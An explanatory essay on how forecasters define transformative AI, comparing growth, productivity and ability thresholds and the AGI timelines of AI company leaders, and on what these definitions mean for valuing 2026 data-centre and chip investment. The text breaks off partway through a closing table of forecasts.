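# Defining transformative AI in economic and investment forecasts, and valuing data centres under those definitions

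## The basic terms and the sums at stake

A forecast of economic growth, company profits or spending on data centres could include the claim that transformative artificial intelligence (AI) will arrive by 2030. "Transformative" means that the AI has a very large effect on the economy or society, but forecasters differ widely on how large. Under one definition, the claim goes with economic growth of about 4% a year, and under another, with growth of 30%.

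The lower figure comes from *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a survey that asked economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, proven forecasters and members of the public to suppose that AI systems surpass humans at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. In that scenario, the experts expected US growth to rise to around 4% a year by 2050, though the economists expected a little less, at 3.5%. Without that assumption, the median in every group was 2.5%. Growth in the postwar American boom also averaged about 4%, according to Morningstar's *AI Isn't the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect*.

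The higher figure comes from Davidson's *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. Davidson asked whether the world economy could grow by 30% a year, ten times its average since 1900, and estimated at least a 10% chance that AI would cause this in this century. His colleague Ajeya Cotra defines transformative AI as AI that drives world output to grow by roughly 20–30% a year.

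An economy growing at a rate g a year doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years, which is about 18 years at 4% and about 2.6 years at 30%. If each rate held from 2030 to 2050, the slower economy would grow to 2.2 times its starting size and the faster one to 190 times.

The comparison is a little rough, since one figure is for the United States and the other is for the world. The 4% is also only what experts think would follow from a certain level of AI ability, so AI could reach that level on schedule and growth could still disappoint. But Cotra's 20–30% is part of the definition, so AI that didn't produce that growth wouldn't count as transformative.

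### Output, productivity and ability

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of all the goods and services a country produces in a year, and growth figures normally exclude inflation. Gross world product is the same measure for the whole world. Coyle and Poquiz argue that GDP misses free digital goods and quality improvements in personalised services, according to a summary of their work in Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek's *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*. AI could therefore change daily life a good deal before the change appeared in the statistics.

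Economists split growth in output into the part that comes from using more labour and capital (machines, buildings, software) and a remainder. The remainder is total factor productivity, or TFP. In the standard accounting:

output growth = TFP growth + (capital's share of income × capital growth) + (labour's share of income × labour growth)

If capital earns a third of all income and grows by 3% a year while hours worked stay flat, it adds one percentage point to growth. For the economy to grow by 4%, TFP must supply the other three. A firm that doubles its output by buying twice as many machines and hiring twice as many people raises GDP but leaves TFP unchanged. A TFP threshold, such as the three to five times historical growth that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) attributes to three economists in the field, therefore excludes growth that comes only from adding equipment, which a GDP threshold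 would count.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most or all of the cognitive work that people do. The term describes what AI can do, whereas transformative AI describes AI's effect on the economy or society. Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal (2024) make the same distinction in *The Economics of Transformative AI*. They start from Holden Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI, which requires a transition at least as big as the agricultural or industrial revolution.

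Many authors ignore this distinction. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) defines the term as algorithms that let unaided machines do every economically valuable task better than humans, which is an ability, and a very demanding one. *The Economics of Transformative AI* (Korinek, 2024) uses it for systems on the way to mastering all human cognitive work. Readers who skip the definition will sometimes compare a date for a technology with a date for an economic boom.

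Those dates could be very far apart, because AI's abilities alone do not determine how fast the economy grows. The research institute RAND simulated a world in which AI can replace human workers completely and another in which it only assists them. Full replacement added an average of 3.8 percentage points to annual GDP growth (the median was 2.6), which RAND treats as an upper bound on the gains. That is a huge increase by historical standards, but far below 30%. Forecasters can also agree on when AGI will arrive and still disagree widely about GDP. Karger and colleagues found that most of their experts' disagreement about long-run growth came from different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less from beliefs about how fast AI would improve.

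### Chips, data centres and better methods

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers. Training a model means feeding it large amounts of data and adjusting the numbers until its outputs improve. Running it, or inference, means using the finished numbers to answer a question or carry out a task. Most of the cost of training comes before a model earns anything, while the cost of running it recurs with every use. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's inputs, the cost of each use depends on which model is used, how long the request and the answer are, and how much the model "thinks" in between.

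Training and running AI models both use compute, meaning computing capacity, and rely on specialised chips. The best known are graphics processing units (GPUs), where Nvidia is the leading company, and Google's TPUs. Chips are not fully interchangeable between the two jobs. Google now makes one version of its TPU for training and another for running models, according to Techzine's *Quarterly results* (2026). A chip's value may therefore depend on which job is in demand.

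An AI data centre is a building, or a group of neighbouring buildings, full of such chips. It can be pictured in layers. Epoch AI starts with the GPUs, then adds the rest of each server (ordinary processors, storage, the links between chips), the switches and management machines that join servers together, and finally the facility's cooling, lighting and electrical losses. In a liquid-cooled hall, coolant carries heat from the racks to a stream of water, which releases it outdoors. The layers may not lose value together, because a better chip can make an old one unattractive while the building and its power supply remain useful.

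According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a single site, OpenAI's Stargate Abilene, will cost $32 billion and need enough electricity for the population of Seattle. It will have more than 250 times the computing power of the machine that trained GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Few companies can pay for such sites. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Companies with the largest fleets of data centres are called hyperscalers.

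Better methods can increase AI performance without more chips. They raise algorithmic efficiency, which is the amount of AI performance that a given amount of computing yields. Korinek cites an estimate from 2024 or earlier that algorithmic efficiency was improving 2.5-fold a year, while the compute used to train leading systems was growing fourfold. Together, these amount to a tenfold annual rise in what researchers call effective compute. With the efficiency gain alone, a training run that needed 1,000 chips for a month would need only 400 of the same chips a year later to reach the same result in the same time.

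That estimate is old, and it concerns training. For running models, Meta told investors in October 2026 that it expects to make its Muse AI more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year (quoted in Fitzgerald, 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). This is a company's hope about its own product, and cost efficiency can also come from cheaper chips. Still, Meta was planning to spend at least $135 billion on infrastructure in 2026 even though it expected to need less than a tenth as much money for each unit of work.

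### The bill for 2026

Capital expenditure, or capex, is money spent on assets that last for years, such as land, buildings and chips. A company pays for the asset at the start but deducts the cost from its profits in instalments, called depreciation. Alphabet, Google's parent, generally depreciates its servers over six years. If a company buys $6 billion of servers and spreads the cost evenly over that period, it pays $6 billion in the first year, but its profit before tax falls by only $1 billion. After three years, its accounts still list the servers at $3 billion, regardless of what a buyer would pay for them.

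This is how the hyperscalers can be highly profitable and still short of cash. In their latest quarter, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle spent $230.4 billion on property and equipment, $31.8 billion more than the cash their operations brought in, according to PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026). Today's profits also depend partly on a guess about how long the equipment will stay useful.

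Published totals for 2026 range from under $600 billion to $1 trillion, mostly because they cover different things. The firmest numbers come from the companies' own guidance after their third-quarter results, which Fitzgerald adds up for the four biggest spenders. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) includes SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, and uses the top of each company's range. Goldman Sachs tries to measure AI investment itself, whoever makes it, in *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026). *Nvidia Stock Plunges Nearly 8% in Steepest Drop Since April 2025* (International Business Times, 2026) reports a JPMorgan estimate second-hand.

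| Amount in 2026 | Whose spending | What it includes | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $720–740 billion | Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta | All capex, for AI or not, anywhere in the world | Fitzgerald |
| Up to $828 billion | The same four and SpaceX | All capex, at the top of each range | Quiroz-Gutierrez |
| $794 billion | US hyperscalers | All capex, by analysts' consensus in August | Goldman Sachs |
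| About $900 billion | Worldwide | "AI spending", with no account of what that covers | JPMorgan, in International Business Times |
| About $1 trillion | Public and private companies worldwide | AI-related investment only | Goldman Sachs |
| $581 billion | The same companies, inside the US | The American part of the $1 trillion | Goldman Sachs |

Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026), among others, puts the four companies' AI-related spending at "close to $750 billion", but that figure is their total capex. The gap of $10 billion or more from Fitzgerald's range is unsurprising because companies define capex differently and only some include finance leases (long rentals that work much like purchases), as Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release* points out.

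For AI investment worldwide, the Goldman Sachs estimate is the best of these, because its method is public and its economists checked it. They started with hyperscalers' capex and subtracted its 2022 level, assuming that nearly all the increase since then went to AI. They then added private AI companies and AI-exposed firms abroad, and removed finance leases where they could, to avoid counting the same hardware for both its owner and its tenant. Two separate calculations, one from the profits of companies exposed to the build-out and one from official investment and trade data, also came to around $1 trillion. Goldman Sachs concedes that some of the assumptions are hard to verify. The estimate dates from August, but the four companies' combined guidance has barely moved since July, so there is little reason to revise it. For the finances of the big four, the $720–740 billion figure is the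 better one to use.

One trillion dollars is about 0.9% of world output, and the American part is about 1.8% of US GDP. Goldman Sachs estimates that AI investment since 2022 will total $1.8 trillion by the end of 2026. More than half of that total falls in 2026, so the world's stock of AI equipment is very new and most of its cost has not yet been deducted from profits.

### What happened, and what is it worth?

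A reader of any forecast that depends on transformative AI has to work out what event the forecast is about and what existing chips and data centres would be worth if that event happened. Identifying the event means knowing which threshold of ability or economic effect defines it, and where that threshold is measured.

The event affects the value of the equipment by changing what people will pay for AI work and how much compute that work takes. In Davidson's account of how AI could produce growth of 30% a year, AI systems develop better software and hardware and generate more wealth, all of which allow more AI systems, which come up with more ideas. Demand for compute would presumably be enormous in such an economy, but the same loop would also produce better chips, which would compete with those already installed.

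Now take the 4% case. The scenario that Karger and colleagues put to their experts includes autonomous AI researchers who compress years of research into months or days, so better methods and better chips could come quickly there too. Output, though, grows only about as fast as it did in the 1950s and 60s. The owner of a 2026 data centre might face all the new competition with much less of the boom. (Or might not: spending on compute could still soar in a slow-growing economy if AI took over work that employers now pay wages for.)

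A definition based only on ability leaves even more open. The one in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* is met once machines do every valuable task better than people, whether that takes every chip in existence or a small fraction of them. Korinek expects that computers and robots, which factories can keep making, may become cheaper relative to other things, while land, raw materials and perhaps energy become more expensive. If so, a data centre's site and power supply could gain value while its chips lose it.

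## Choosing a threshold of economic effect

In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) defined transformative AI as AI that sets off a change "comparable to (or more significant than)" the agricultural or industrial revolution. Many later writers start from this definition, which doesn't specify a growth rate. Karnofsky wanted to know how much of Open Philanthropy's attention AI deserved, so he asked whether it could match the most significant developments in history.

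Karnofsky thought that this left a great deal to judgment, and added a more detailed definition. AI meets it by fitting any one of these descriptions:

- It can do everything that human scientists do, without their help, in developing some other technology that people eventually credit as the main driver of such a transition.
- It can perform, unaided and at about the cost of employing people, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016 or earned over half of the world's wages.
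- It is a technology with AI at its centre, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, and becomes the main driver of such a transition itself.

The test of jobs and wages is the easiest to check, partly because Karnofsky tied it to the jobs of 2016. A test based on whatever work people currently do would keep changing, since workers take on new tasks as old ones are automated. Brynjolfsson and colleagues noted in their 2024 draft that machines have probably taken over more than 80% of the tasks people performed in 1800. But Karnofsky's test is one of ability and cost, so AI could pass it before any employer had replaced a worker. He accepted that neither of his definitions strictly implies the other, though he expected AI that met the detailed one to meet the broad one too.

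He preferred a definition based on effects rather than abilities because AI might change the world while lacking most human skills. A system that could only read scientific papers, propose hypotheses and design experiments might speed up technological progress as much as the industrial revolution did, but a forecast about human-level AI would not cover it.

A practical drawback of the historical comparison is that people take it to mean a smaller change than intended. According to Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, most people who encounter the definition misunderstand it, perhaps because "fourth industrial revolution" usually refers to a much more modest change. He charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history. The change that followed the industrial revolution was much larger than anything else on the charts, including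 the Black Death, both world wars, and the later waves of technology known as the second and third industrial revolutions.

Muehlhauser also distinguishes between when transformative AI is developed and when its effect occurs. Open Philanthropy gave at least a 10% chance that someone would develop transformative AI by 2036, but it did not necessarily expect the full effect by then. AI would meet the definition by that date if it had made the effect more or less inevitable, and the economic boom itself could come decades later.

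Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, split the term into levels to include technology as important as electricity. Every level requires "practically irreversible change", meaning change that no group could undo, whatever its will, knowledge and resources. The levels differ in how many parts of life the change reaches and how large it is.

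AI is "narrowly transformative" if it could irreversibly change one domain, as nuclear weapons changed warfare. It is simply "transformative" if it could irreversibly change most important aspects of life and society, as electricity and the internal combustion engine did. A key indicator of this level is an economy-wide rise in productivity. "Radically transformative" AI could also bring radical changes in measures of human progress and well-being, on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution.

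So Karnofsky's "transformative" matches Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's "radically transformative", and their "transformative" includes changes that he would exclude. They also define each level by AI's *potential* to cause the change, because nobody can be sure of the effect in advance. That lets people apply the label early, but it makes a forecast very hard to refute, because AI that never raised productivity might still have had the potential to do so.

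### Thresholds with a number in them

In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) defines explosive growth as growth in gross world product of more than 30% a year. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) uses the same threshold. Davidson illustrates the speed with electrification, which took from 1880 to 1950 in Britain and the United States but would have taken seven years in an economy changing ten times as fast.

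The 30% figure is a round number, and nothing special happens to an economy at that rate, but it fits a historical pattern. In the data Davidson uses, annual growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3%, and then hundreds of years to reach 3%, so 30% would be the next tenfold step. A threshold this high excludes even the growth that Karger and colleagues' experts expected from very capable AI. That growth would roughly fit the "standard story", in which nothing fundamental changes, because Davidson counts a rise to 4% a year as part of that story.

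Strictly, explosive growth refers only to how fast output grows, whatever the cause. Cotra's definition of transformative AI also requires AI to drive the growth.

*A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) sets a much lower threshold. As Wladawsky-Berger relays it, transformative AI increases TFP growth by "at least 3 to 5 times the historical averages". The three economists suggest that this might happen because AI makes radically new products and processes possible, makes cognitive labour abundant relative to everything else, or creates new kinds of economic organisation.

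This wording is ambiguous. A minimum of "3 to 5 times" could mean three or five, and an increase *by* three times the average, read literally, would take growth to four times its old rate. The definition in this form also gives no period, although the economists can't have a single good year in mind. The natural reading is that TFP growth reaches at least three times its old average and stays there for years, but a forecaster who uses the threshold should state this reading explicitly.

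These three economists have also used other definitions, so a forecast that cites them has to cite a particular paper. Their 2024 draft used Karnofsky's definition. For a conference in September 2025, they asked the speakers to assume a "country of geniuses in a data center", a phrase from Dario Amodei of the AI developer Anthropic. Agrawal and colleagues explain it as millions of systems at or beyond the level of the world's brightest minds in virtually all cognitive fields, each working 10 to 100 times faster than a person. In December 2025, they and two co-editors used a definition that combined an effect with an ability. As quoted by Wladawsky-Berger, it requires a transformation comparable to the Industrial Revolution "but on a much shorter timescale", from systems that surpass the most capable humans in multiple fields. By July 2026, they were among the organisers of a public statement,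 Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), which warned of a transformation larger than the Industrial Revolution.

### What the TFP threshold means for output

If TFP grew 4% a year, output per worker would grow faster than that, because a more productive economy also builds more capital. Comparing the 4% directly with Davidson's 30% therefore understates its effect on output.

The standard growth accounting also works per worker. RAND's version has an extra term for better-skilled workers, but suppose that skills and working hours stay constant, and write α for capital's share of income. Then:

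growth of output per worker = TFP growth + α × growth of capital per worker

Going further requires an assumption about capital. The usual one is a *steady state*, in which capital per worker grows at the same rate as output per worker. An economy that always invests the same fraction of its output tends towards this state. If capital were growing more slowly than output, each year's investment would be larger relative to the existing stock, and capital would speed up until the two rates matched. Putting the same growth rate on both sides of the equation and rearranging gives:

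growth of output per worker = TFP growth ÷ (1 − α)

With TFP growth of 1% and a capital share of 0.35, output per worker grows by 1 ÷ 0.65, or about 1.5% a year. With TFP growth of 4%, it grows by about 6.2%.

| TFP growth a year | Long-run growth of output per worker | Years for output per worker to double |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% (the assumed historical average) | 1.5% | 45 |
| 3% (three times) | 4.6% | 15 |
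| 4% (four times) | 6.2% | 11.6 |
| 5% (five times) | 7.7% | 9.4 |
| 19.5% | 30% | 2.6 |

Over a 45-year working life, output per worker would double at the historical rate of TFP growth and rise almost fifteenfold at four times that rate. The bottom row shows that, with a constant workforce, 30% growth needs TFP to grow nearly twenty times as fast as its assumed average, so the two numerical thresholds are far apart.

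But the economy takes a long time to reach the steady state. Suppose TFP growth jumps from 1% to 4% overnight in an economy with a constant workforce and investment rate, where 5% of the capital wears out each year. Output per worker at first grows by only 4.5% a year, because capital is still growing at its old pace. The rate rises to about 5.2% after ten years and about 5.9% after thirty. A forecast for the 2030s that assumed the steady-state rate of 6.2% from the start would be too high.

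The formula also assumes a constant capital share, which is doubtful if AI takes over much of the work people now do for wages. If capital's share settled at 0.6, TFP growth of 4% would produce output growth of 10%. At a share of about 0.87, it would produce 30%. As the share approaches one, the result grows without limit, and a forecaster needs a full growth model instead. The formula is therefore less reliable for AI that replaces most workers than for AI that makes the present economy much more productive.

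### Level, place, period and cause

A threshold has to specify more than a number, starting with whether AI must raise the *level* of output or its *growth rate*. Cunningham's (2025) collection of economic forecasts about AI includes a scenario by Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek in which AI does both, raising productivity by 18% over ten years and growth by one percentage point from then on. On its own, the 18% boost would add about 1.7 points a year for a decade and then stop. An extra point of growth a year, starting at the same time, would add only about 10% after a decade, but its total effect would overtake the boost in about the seventeenth year and keep growing.

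A short window can therefore make a one-off gain look like a lasting rise in growth. In the extreme scenario in Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, GDP is 32% higher by 2030. That is about 7% a year over four years, which is faster than the economy would grow in the long run with TFP growth of 4%. But the four-year figure does not show how fast the economy would grow in the 2030s.

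It also matters whether the threshold applies to one country or to the world. Davidson describes growth in world output as the sum of growth per head in the most advanced economies, catch-up growth elsewhere, and population growth. Since 1900, output per head in those advanced economies has grown by about 2% a year, while world output has grown by about 3%. World growth could reach a threshold of, say, 5% partly because poorer countries adopted existing technology. Extraordinary growth in one country could also fail to meet a world threshold. If a country with a quarter of the world's output grew by 30% in a year and everyone else grew by 3%, world output would grow by less than 10%, and Cotra's condition would not hold.

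Then there is the period. Productivity figures move with the business cycle, since firms in a recession usually cut production faster than they shed staff and equipment, so a single year says little. A bet between Brynjolfsson and the economist Robert Gordon, which *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started* describes, shows how to handle this. Brynjolfsson wins if productivity in the US private nonfarm business sector grows by more than 1.8% a year on average from the first quarter of 2020 to the last quarter of 2029. That fixes the measure, the country, the sector and the dates. (The measure is labour productivity, which the National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025) defines as GDP per hour worked, so nobody should compare the 1.8% with a TFP threshold.)

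The bet does not specify a cause, so Brynjolfsson could win it for reasons unrelated to AI. US productivity growth has risen from about 1.5% a year to about 2.2% since mid-2022, and Syverson (2026) considers whether AI is responsible. The acceleration began when AI investment was still small relative to the economy, and its start matches a rise in job changes and new businesses that began during the pandemic. But by 2025 AI investment was clearly visible in the national statistics, and firms are adopting AI tools faster, so AI may be contributing now even if something else started the acceleration. Syverson adds that AI becomes a more plausible explanation the longer the acceleration lasts.

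EIG's *Understanding AI and Productivity*, the web version of Syverson's piece, calculates that the acceleration would leave GDP per head 7% higher after a decade than it would otherwise have been. That would be substantial, but the United States had a comparable boom from 1995 to 2004. In the steady-state formula, growth of 2.2% in output per worker corresponds to TFP growth of about 1.4%. So even if AI had caused the whole acceleration and it never faded, TFP would be growing at about 1.4 times its assumed average, well below the threshold, which starts at three times.

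Growth is easier to attribute to AI when the threshold is higher. Many things can add 0.7 of a percentage point to productivity growth, but it is hard to think of anything other than AI that could take world growth to 30% this century. For thresholds in between, the forecaster can write down in advance how fast the economy would grow without AI, and count only growth above that baseline. This prevents anyone from choosing the baseline after seeing the result, though some of the extra growth may still have other causes.

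Given these choices, the TFP threshold might read: "US TFP growth, in the official statistics, averages at least 3% a year over five consecutive calendar years, ending no later than 2040." For forecasts of profits, tax revenue or the return on a data centre, a threshold like this is more useful than Davidson's 30%. Growth in output per worker could triple, upsetting long-range budgets across the country, and a forecaster using the 30% threshold would still say that transformative AI had not arrived. The higher figure suits Davidson's question of whether economic history is about to change course.

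### Waiting for confirmation

Even a carefully worded threshold is crossed only some time after growth accelerates. Suppose that TFP growth jumps from 1% to 4% at the start of 2030 and stays there. The five-year average would not pass 3% until it included the figures for 2033, and a ten-year average would not do so until it included those for 2036. By then, a server that Alphabet bought in early 2030 would have no value left in the company's accounts.

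The wait could be longer, because the benefits of a new technology can take years to reach the statistics. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) reviews Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson's idea of a productivity J-curve. Firms that adopt a general-purpose technology often have to reorganise their work and build up know-how first. Staff spend time on this investment, but much of what they produce goes unmeasured, so productivity looks weak until the gains come through. Growth may also rise too gradually to reach any threshold soon. In a model by the economists Jones and Tonetti, automation makes US growth accelerate over the next 75 years, but "remarkably" slowly.

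Karnofsky's broad definition takes even longer to confirm, since people would have to agree that a transition on the scale of industrialisation had taken place. His detailed definition helps somewhat, because he meant it partly as a way to judge whether transformative AI exists at a given time.

Late confirmation is a serious fault in a definition used for a bet or a loan contract, but a milder one in a definition used for planning. Economists often date a recession after it has ended, and firms still have reason to forecast recessions. Many of these plans also concern the effect on output itself, so planners who replaced it with something easier to observe, such as a test score, would still face the difficulty of estimating the economic effect from that score.

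In the meantime, planners need earlier evidence. In their 2024 draft, Brynjolfsson and colleagues list a wide range of indicators, including AI's use of compute and energy, wages, company formation, share prices and interest rates. They doubt that a threshold on any single indicator would sharply mark the arrival of transformative AI, and would read the indicators together. That is sensible for monitoring, but it can't determine whether a forecast came true unless someone decides beforehand how to weigh indicators that conflict.

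### What GDP misses

GDP is supposed to include improvements in quality. Davidson notes that if phones become twice as valuable to their users, gross world product rises just as it would if twice as many were made. But statisticians have to estimate these improvements, and AI could make that much harder.

Suppose an accountant charges $300 to prepare a tax return and an AI service does it for $3. If statisticians treat the two as the same service, they record a 99% fall in its price and no fall in its quantity, and whatever the customer buys with the remaining $297 counts as growth. If they treat the AI service as a different product, they record a collapse in the output of tax services, which the customer's other purchases roughly offset. GDP then barely moves, even though people are as well off as in the first case. If the AI service is free, the tax return disappears from GDP.

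Because TFP is a remainder, if the statistics miss one percentage point of output growth, they also miss one point of TFP growth, which is as much as the whole historical average in the worked example. Agrawal and colleagues summarise work on this gap by Coyle and Poquiz, who propose broader measures of welfare and data collected in real time. These could improve measurement, but forecasters would have more measures to choose between and no long historical average to multiply by three when setting the threshold.

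GDP can also mislead in the other direction. If two neighbours in a boundary dispute each pay $10,000 for an AI lawyer, mainly to cancel out the other's, both fees count towards GDP even though neither neighbour is better off. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* cites the economist Daron Acemoglu's related warning that cost savings are not the same as welfare gains. Davidson likewise says that explosive growth would not necessarily be good, because that depends on its effects on people and the planet.

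GDP alone is a poor guide to whether AI has improved people's lives, but its omissions matter less when judging whether AI can repay the money spent on it. GDP counts mainly what people pay for, and a free AI tutor that greatly improves a child's education earns the owner of the chips nothing unless somebody pays for it in another way. An investor could therefore reasonably keep a GDP or TFP threshold while agreeing with Coyle and Poquiz about its faults.

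### Large changes without growth

Nuclear weapons permanently changed international politics, but productivity figures don't measure that change. AI could have a similar effect. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone give the examples of drone swarms that alter the nature of war and surveillance that alters the power of states over their citizens. They think wider use of existing AI might be enough to cause such changes, although they believe that whether surveillance entrenches authoritarian governments depends more on politics than on technology. They class these changes as narrow, but concede that lasting authoritarian rule or a war between great powers could have much wider consequences.

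None of this would meet a threshold of 30% growth or of tripled TFP growth. Neither would a catastrophe, such as a war caused by AI that cut world output by a third, even though its economic effect would be one of the largest in history.

This is a good objection to relying on growth, but not to defining transformative AI by its effects. Karnofsky's detailed definition includes surveillance and autonomous weapons if they drive a transition on the required scale. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone also quote a 2018 definition from Allan Dafoe, which refers to "radical changes in welfare, wealth or power" and so covers harm and domination as well as prosperity. Dafoe's definition is less precise than a growth threshold, because there is no agreed statistic for power and no obvious point at which a change in it becomes radical.

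An economic forecaster can keep the growth threshold and forecast events of this kind separately. They could matter a great deal to the owner of a data centre. A government that took over computing capacity for defence or surveillance might suddenly change the building's value to its owner without visibly affecting TFP.

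## Reading definitions based on ability or revenue

AI companies and most timeline forecasters use definitions based on what an AI system can do. One advantage of these definitions is that anyone with access to a system can test it, without waiting for five years of productivity figures. They are harder to apply than they look, because a system can be very good at one task and poor at another, and people disagree about which tasks matter.

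OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces that wording, unchanged, back to at least March 2019. But "most" could refer to tasks, hours or wages. If office work made up 40% of hours and 55% of wages, AI that outperformed people at all office work, but only office work, would meet the definition measured by wages but not by hours. The definition also gives no date. The nearest thing to one in late 2026 is a September post by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, quoted in ASCII.jp's *「AGIは到来した」NVIDIAジェンスン・フアンCEOが断言 一方で異論も* (2026). He wrote that the company was "moving into the AGI era", and left readers to decide whether that meant the current model, the last one or the next.

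Dario Amodei of Anthropic prefers the term "powerful AI". In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he described a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can work alone on a task for days or weeks. It has no body, but it can control equipment through a computer. The definition also requires enough hardware to run millions of copies, which together form his "country of geniuses in a data center". An equally capable model would not qualify if it needed so many chips that only a thousand copies could run at once.

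Amodei thought in 2024 that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer. At Davos in January 2026, he said he expected AI to handle most software engineering from start to finish within six to twelve months, according to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026). This second forecast is narrower, because AI could do that work and still be useless in a biology laboratory.

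Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, places "minimal AGI", "full AGI" and artificial superintelligence on a scale of increasing ability. Minimal AGI is an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. Full AGI covers the whole range of human thought, including new scientific theories and symphonies, and artificial superintelligence goes beyond that. In Legg's proposed test for minimal AGI, people have months to search for an ordinary cognitive task that the system fails.

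In September 2026 Legg was still "comfortable" with a 50% chance of minimal AGI by 2028, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. On 25 November he went higher, to over 50% before 2028 with a provisional estimate of 65%, as Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. ("By 2028" can include the year 2028 and "before 2028" can't, so the two forecasts may differ by a year as well as by 15 points.)

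Demis Hassabis, who runs the same company, sets a much higher bar. At Davos in January 2026, he defined AGI as a system with "all the cognitive capabilities" humans can exhibit. *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* (Marcus, 2026) quotes the passage at length. The system would have to produce a theory like Einstein's and a new style of art like Picasso's. He then added that it would also need the physical skill of elite athletes.

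He put that five to ten years away. By May he was suggesting about 2030, and in October he said two to three years, which Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) takes to mean 2028 or 2029. His forecast moved several years closer in nine months. Some of that shift could come from a change of definition, because Google DeepMind also uses a plainer one, a system with the cognitive capabilities of the human brain, which leaves out the athletes. Anyone quoting the October date would need to check which definition goes with it.

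Even on the plainer definition, Hassabis and Legg seem to disagree. Legg expects full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI. If minimal AGI arrived in 2028, full AGI would follow in 2031–34, years after Hassabis expects it.

### Thresholds for AI researchers and top experts

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, defines its milestones by what an AI company would choose to give up. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the Automated Coder arrives when a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) arrives when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI.

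The choice is hypothetical, and the company doesn't have to fire anyone. People working with AI might still do better than either alone, so a company could reach the SAR threshold and keep hiring.

Top-Expert-Dominating AI, or TED-AI, is much broader. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes it as better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. Earlier in the year, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* required only that it be at least as good as those experts at virtually all *cognitive* tasks. The newer wording literally includes surgery and bricklaying, but Lifland and colleagues also describe TED-AI as able to automate all white-collar work, so they probably still mean cognitive tasks.

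On 10 November 2026, all of them forecast that SAR would probably arrive in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows development by much. They also gave a 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028. Less than three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given SAR only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

Their main reason was a report by METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7, and they projected that forward in several ways. When they kept only the runs of their existing model that matched this speed-up, the median date for SAR was February 2027. Extending the trend in staff's own estimates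 of how much AI raised their productivity gave mid-2028.

The public can't check the most important evidence. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but the company redacted the key data as proprietary. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions and said it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

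Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that even if METR is right, its report is about automating AI research and contains no evidence on how easily SAR would lead to TED-AI. That step might need data from other fields, which AI researchers can't collect just by thinking faster. He also thinks some of the acceleration probably comes from more computing power for experiments, in which case faster progress depends partly on having more chips.

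This is a strong argument for keeping the two thresholds apart. The SAR forecast for 2027 has direct evidence behind it, although outsiders have seen little of that evidence. The TED-AI forecast needs the same evidence and a further assumption, so it should carry less weight in a plan for 2028. The group's forecasts have also moved a lot in both directions. In February 2026 the group assessed its own predictions and found that progress was running at about two-thirds of the pace in *AI 2027*. According to Observer, the group's revised dates for AGI at that point were 2029 to 2032.

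| Event | Forecaster | Forecast | When made |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AGI, in OpenAI's sense | Brockman | The "AGI era" is beginning | September 2026 |
| Powerful AI | Amodei | As early as 2026, perhaps much later | 2024 |
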